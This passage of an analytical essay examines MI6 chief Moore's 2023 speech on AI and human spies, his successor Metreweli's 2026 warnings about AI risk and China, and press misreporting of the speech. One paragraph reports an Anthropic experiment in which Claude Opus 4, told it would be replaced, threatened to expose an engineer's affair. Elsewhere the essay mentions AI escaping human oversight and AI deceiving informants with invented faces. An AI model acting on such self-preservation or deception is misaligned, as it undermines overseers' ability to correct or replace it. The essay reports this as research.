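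He also did not foresee how China's influence would spread. In August 2026 Alibaba said that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months, ahead of the open models from Meta and Google (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*). A company that runs Qwen on its own computers need not send any data to China, so the data trap in its original form does not apply. But the company still depends on a model that was trained under Chinese law and whose behaviour is hard to inspect fully.

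### Winning a race while seeking an agreement

In his Prague speech, Moore wanted both to beat China in AI and to reach an understanding with it. These aims conflict because a country afraid of losing the race has reason to cut safety tests short and hide what its systems can do, while an agreement would require it to accept limits and let others check its compliance.

Moore reduced the conflict by defining the race narrowly. He wanted to be first in "the ethical and safe use of AI", and a country that finds a reliable way to test a dangerous model loses little by sharing the method. He also pointed to "our shared interest in understanding the power of AI", which he hoped "may yet lead to agreement on global coordination". Yet he followed the promise to win with a list of Chinese and British advantages, and ended by praising the "unique competitive edge" that freedom gives. This is how rivals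 ordinarily talk, and a Chinese official would probably have taken it that way.

Moore missed a stronger argument for human spies, which is that they could help check whether rival states were keeping to agreements on AI. Satellites could count missile silos during the Cold War, but they cannot show what a data centre is training, whereas a human agent inside a laboratory might know. Moore did forecast that MI6 would have to discover how hostile states were using AI, which is much of the work that checking such an agreement would require.

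Moore did seek common ground with Beijing. He said China's "draft AI regulations" emphasised "veracity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity", and he agreed with them: "Let's make those fine words a reality not a slogan." The Cyberspace Administration of China had published its draft on generative AI in April 2023, but it had already replaced it with the final Interim Measures on 13 July, six days before he spoke. These took effect on 15 August.

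The slip matters a little because the wording had changed. The four qualities Moore listed come from a clause about training data. The draft required companies to be able to guarantee them, while the final version calls for effective measures to improve them. Both versions also require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values", so an accurate chatbot account of the Tiananmen Square massacre would still break the rules. Moore presumably knew this, and his remark about slogans reads as a polite way of saying so.

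The coordination he hoped for began quite well. At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, persuaded the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, to sign a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up what is now the AI Security Institute. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu, promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

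None of these was a binding treaty, and the group soon divided. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but Britain and the United States refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity and did not deal adequately with national security. China and the United States, the two largest AI powers, were still talking in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. Before the visit, Hall reported in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Xi and Donald Trump were set to discuss AI safety. Hall also pointed out that the popularity of Chinese open-weight models exposed the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

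### Metreweli's warnings in Doha

Moore described hostile states as the source of the danger. In Doha, Metreweli added private "rogue actors" and the possibility that AI systems would escape human control. ABC News quotes her as saying that MI6 was watching how AI was "being used and abused" by states and others. Moore's prediction about the service's future work therefore seems to have come true, at least by MI6's own account.

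Her most immediate warning was about hacking. Defenders had spent recent weeks rushing to fix software flaws that AI had discovered, before attackers could exploit them, according to Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026). She expected "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption". Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, reports that Burnham had told Parliament that week that AI tools had already enabled an attack on Britain's benefits system.

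She also raised "potentially catastrophic risks", saying that AI might speed up access to chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, and help attackers target critical infrastructure or the cryptography that banking and private communication depend on. Moore mentioned none of these in Prague, conceding only that nobody could be sure where AI would lead. The idea that AI could be catastrophic was already familiar. Seven weeks before he spoke, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction. He may have thought the subject a distraction from Russia and China, or too speculative for the head of an intelligence service.

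Metreweli had no such reservation and called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "imminent". She said AI's capabilities must not "surge beyond our ability to oversee or control them". The worry is that each generation of AI could help design a more capable successor faster than people can learn to supervise it.

Some experts inside the industry share this concern. Lin reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than one in ten. This is a personal estimate that no experiment can confirm. A 2025 experiment did show, however, that a model can act against the people overseeing it. Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of a fictional company, which revealed that an engineer planned to replace the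 model and was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave blackmail as a last resort, so the result doesn't show how often a model would act this way in normal use.

Metreweli asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test their most advanced models before release. If a model had serious offensive capabilities, she wanted defenders to get it first. Early testing matters most for open-weight models, because a later correction can't fix the dangerous copies people already have. Metreweli called release "a one-way door", according to Lin. Moore's data trap was also irreversible, but in 2023 he was worried about data flowing into China, and now models are flowing out.

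Funding for the testing is still small. According to Constantin, Metreweli said that the AI Security Institute receives 0.004 percent of global spending on AI. Companies grant testers some access voluntarily. Lin reports that in October 2026 Anthropic let six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, see roughly as much as the company's in-house risk assessors do. METR does not need the company's permission to publish what it finds, but Anthropic can make it withhold certain kinds of information.

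Metreweli was more specific about China than Moore had been. She still described the country as a challenge to British security, but said that Britain and China could agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, testing, and the principle that "humans, not algorithms, must remain in control". A hotline would commit rivals to less than a treaty would, since neither side would have to stop developing AI, and it could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Britain also plans to seek a global agreement on AI during its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China.

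## How the press reported the remarks on AI

Before Moore spoke in Prague, several news organisations reported his view that AI would not replace human spies, using extracts that the British government had released that morning. After the speech, most coverage focused on his appeal to Russians and mentioned AI further down or not at all.

### The advance extracts

In the AP story *Britain’s MI6 intelligence chief says AI won’t replace the need for human spies*, Lawless (2023) wrote that AI would change espionage but "won't replace the need for human spies". The Independent posted the story on its website at 08:12 and added its own version, Sengupta (2023), *MI6 chief: Human spies even more important in age of AI*, eight minutes later. The South African site TechCentral ran Bloomberg's report under the headline "MI6 chief says human intelligence, not AI, is future of spying".

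None of these reporters mentioned the appeal to Russians, and they would probably have reported a public invitation to commit treason if they had seen it. Everything they quoted about AI comes from four consecutive paragraphs, about 150 of the roughly 700 words Moore gave to the subject. The government therefore seems to have released those paragraphs and a summary of what he would say about Ukraine, Africa and Iran, but not the appeal.

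Holding it back made sense because an early release would have given Moscow a morning to answer before Moore spoke and left little new for the afternoon. The paragraphs on AI suited a preview because they were short, quotable and easy to follow without background. But they stop just before Moore described how MI6 uses AI, so morning readers missed the main qualification to his confident conclusion, his concession that machines might one day predict human behaviour better than people can.

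Editors could still choose which of the speech's subjects to put in the headline. Rappler, a Philippine site, ran a news agency's preview under a headline about AI being unable to replace spies. Free Malaysia Today's *UK spy chief to touch on Russia’s failure in Ukraine* (2023) is almost word for word the same article, and its opening sentence mentions both subjects.

AI was also unusually topical that week. On 18 July, the day before the speech, the United Nations Security Council held its first debate on the subject, and Guterres thanked Britain for convening it (*Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, chaired the debate and said that the biggest changes from AI were still to come (*United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*). China said the technology should not become a "runaway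 horse" (Global News, *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI*). Britain was also preparing for the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety that November. Bloomberg mentioned both the debate and the summit, though it put the debate on Monday instead of Tuesday.

The AI headlines were close to MI6's own account of the speech. The three main themes listed on MI6's web page include the claim that human intelligence is "even more vital in the age of Artificial Intelligence", but not the invitation to Russians.

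### After the speech

Reuters' first report after the speech, Holden and Young's *UK MI6 spy chief tells Russians: "Our door is always open"*, covered only the invitation to Russians. The agency's fuller version ran in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah as *UK spy agency MI6 calls on Russians to 'join hands' as agents* (2023) and on DT Next as *UK's MI6 boss says Putin under pressure*. Both led with Russia and mentioned AI only near the end. Daily Sabah first posted its story at 11:13 British time, so the emphasis had begun to shift within about three hours of the morning reports.

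Other outlets also gave AI little prominence or left it out. The BBC's *Disaffected Russians spying for UK, says MI6 head* left AI until last, and Paton Walsh and Krebs did not mention it in their report for CNN. The contrast is clearest in The Independent, where Sengupta led on AI at 08:20 but did not mention it in a second report, filed from Prague at 16:15. That report, *‘Their secrets will be safe with us’* (Sengupta, 2023), described "an extraordinarily public recruitment drive".

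Moore's appeal to Russians was bigger news than his remarks on AI, which were a forecast that nobody could check yet. A serving chief of MI6 was asking Russian officials to betray their government in wartime, and Moscow replied the same day. The appeal also gave reporters more material. An officer told Sengupta that the number of Russians agreeing to help Western services was "surprising but very, very welcome". In the questions after the speech, Moore joked that Prigozhin had been a traitor at breakfast, pardoned by supper and invited to tea two days later, a line that AP and Reuters both used. The answers that reporters quoted from that session were about Russia and the war, not AI.

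AP was the main exception. Lawless (2023) began *British spies using AI to disrupt flow of weapons to Russia* by reporting that British spies were already using AI to hamper the supply of weapons to Russia. That connected AI with the war and was probably the best news story in Moore's remarks on AI, though he had said little about it.

Fox News published two stories that day. *Britain's Secret Intelligence Service chief says AI won't replace need for human spies* (Pritchett, 2023) put the appeal near the end, while Wallace (2023) led with it and mentioned AI only as a threat, an asset and a tool against arms shipments. *MI6 Is Using AI to Augment the Secret Work of Its Human Spies*, from the technology site DIGIT, emphasised what MI6 was doing with AI, which was closer to the new information in the speech than another assurance that AI would not replace spies.

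### What the reports changed

The subheading on AP's morning story in The Independent said that AI would "never" replace the need for human spies. Lawless, who wrote the story, had said only that it "won't". City AM's *MI6 chief calls for Russians to spy for UK*, a PA news agency report, also reported Moore as saying that technology would "never replace human agents".

Moore did not say in the published text that AI would not, or would never, replace human spies. He used the word "replace" once, to say that AI was not replacing his staff's judgement about how people might act. He called it "likely" that AI would make services such as his more necessary. He was firmer about the bond between people who confide in each other, which he said would "always" exist. "Never" is therefore a fair paraphrase of his view of that bond, but it presents his forecast for intelligence services as certain.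 "Won't replace" is a reasonable summary of the whole argument, although it also omits the "likely".

Bloomberg went further, reporting in its opening sentence that Moore said AI would never replace human influence "in preventing terrorist attacks". The published text does not support this. Moore's claim was about espionage in general, and he mentions terrorism only once, when he says that agents can sometimes influence decisions inside "a government or terrorist group". Bloomberg may have built on that phrase because the Home Office had published a counter-terrorism strategy the day before, which the article also discusses.

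According to Sengupta's morning story, Moore would also call for "extensive human oversight over technology to ensure public safety". The published text contains no such call. Moore said that MI6 wanted to master the "ethical and safe use of AI" and that protecting citizens required understanding the threat. These were aims for MI6, and he proposed no rules for anyone else. The line in Sengupta's story is closer to Metreweli's position in 2026 than to Moore's in 2023. It may have come from a briefing or from a draft that later changed.

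In AP's report after the speech, Lawless wrote that Moore had called China the "single most important strategic focus" of MI6. Moore had used those words about Russia, to say that it was *not* the most important focus, before adding that China received more resources than anywhere else. The quotation is therefore wrong, though it is natural to infer that China was the main focus. The summary above South China Morning Post's *Britain’s MI6 chief says his spies are using AI to disrupt flow* repeated the misquotation. AP also put it in the same sentence as Moore's prediction that MI6 would have to investigate how hostile states were using AI, which made the prediction sound like a remark about China, although Moore had named no state there.

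Some reports made Moore sound less alarmed than he was. The BBC and City AM wrote that AI "may also be used" by hostile states in damaging ways. He had said that authoritarian regimes were already using it, increasingly, to spread disinformation.

A few differences between the press quotations and the published text are too small to matter, and some may reflect what Moore said aloud. For example, Reuters quoted him as expecting to obtain "evidence" on hostile states' use of AI, while the published text and AP both have "intelligence". MI6 calls the published text a transcript, so it is unlikely to omit a whole passage on terrorism or human oversight.

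### Two meanings of "spies"

The word "spies" in the most common headline also blurred Moore's argument, because it can mean either the agents who supply secrets or the intelligence officers who recruit them. The press used it for both. In AP's later story, the "British spies" using AI are MI6's staff, but the "spies" who can influence decisions inside a government are MI6's agents. The BBC added to the confusion by writing that Moore's door was open to Russians who wanted "to join the UK spy agency", as though he were hiring staff rather than recruiting agents.

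The distinction between agents and officers matters because Moore's case is strong for agents but more doubtful for officers, since AI can already do some of their work. A reader told that AI won't replace "human spies" would assume that both were equally safe from replacement.

### The missing concession

Moore's most surprising remark about AI was that digital tools might come to predict human behaviour better than people can. Of the full reports published after the speech, Euronews' *Human spies won’t be replaced by artificial intelligence, Britain’s MI6 chief says* reported this remark best. It paraphrased the remark and then quoted his point that an "extraordinary bond" would still allow one person to confide in another. It left out only that he had first said "understand" and then corrected himself to "predict".

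AP, Reuters, the BBC, PA and both Fox News stories left out the concession. The BBC and PA quoted Moore's remark that AI augmented his staff's judgement, and also the sentence on weapons, which comes immediately before the concession in the speech.

The press reports did keep the phrase "startling speed", so their readers knew that Moore expected rapid progress. But it is easier to see how human spies would survive fast progress in general than progress at predicting people. Without the concession about predicting people, Moore seemed to be saying that machines would handle data and humans would handle people, which is easier to defend than the position he took.

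### Later responses to the argument

None of the full news reports quoted an outside expert on whether Moore was right about AI, which is understandable on the day of a speech. The commentary did not assess this either. Galeotti, writing the next day, discussed only recruitment.

Published responses to the AI argument have remained scarce. Mulligan suggests a reason: work on AI and intelligence has concentrated on analysis, and has paid much less attention to agents and the officers who run them. Moore's successor did take up one of his phrases, whether or not she had it from him. In Prague he said that his agency was "dedicated to preserving human agency", and Metreweli made human agency the theme of her speech in December 2025. The press again found the technology more newsworthy. Harding (2025), in *Britain's new spy chief Blaise Metreweli tells agents to take a quantum leap*, opened with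 the need for MI6 officers to "master technology". (The headline called them agents.)

The SCSP report uses the speech most extensively. It quotes the "extraordinary bond" and applies Moore's remark about "new questions we didn't know to ask" to analysts. It also describes how software might imitate such a bond. An AI system could detect anxiety in a potential agent's voice and respond with reassurance, or appear on a video call with an invented face. The potential agent might come to see it as an unusually understanding friend.

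SCSP also gives a reason for caution that Moore did not. Agents who found out they had risked their lives on the word of a machine might feel betrayed and stop cooperating. This is a better argument for human officers than the claim that software cannot win people's confidence, because it applies even if software can. But it depends on agents discovering the deception, and a service might gamble that they never would.

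Mulligan, writing in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, reaches Moore's conclusion in nearly the same words, though he does not cite the speech. He doubts that AI will make human intelligence a relic and says "the opposite is likely true". He compares this to betting on horses. In the 1980s, gamblers with data and statistical models began to beat experienced judges of horses. Now that every serious gambler has such models, they give nobody an edge, and a good eye for a horse is useful again. The comparison only partly supports Moore, because a gambler with a good eye and no model would still lose.

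Mulligan disagrees with Moore about persuasion. He writes that AI already rivals people at it in some limited settings, though one might think it "a quintessentially human skill". He therefore suggests that officers use AI to rehearse their approach to an agent, or even take its advice through a hidden earpiece during a meeting.

He would also consider letting AI handle the first contact with people who turn up offering secrets. Many of the best agents began as volunteers, so a service cannot simply turn such people away. But most volunteers are fabricators, mentally disturbed, or sent by a hostile service, and some are dangerous to meet. An AI interviewer could screen them before any officer was exposed. A Russian who took up Moore's invitation might then have to convince an AI before speaking to an officer.
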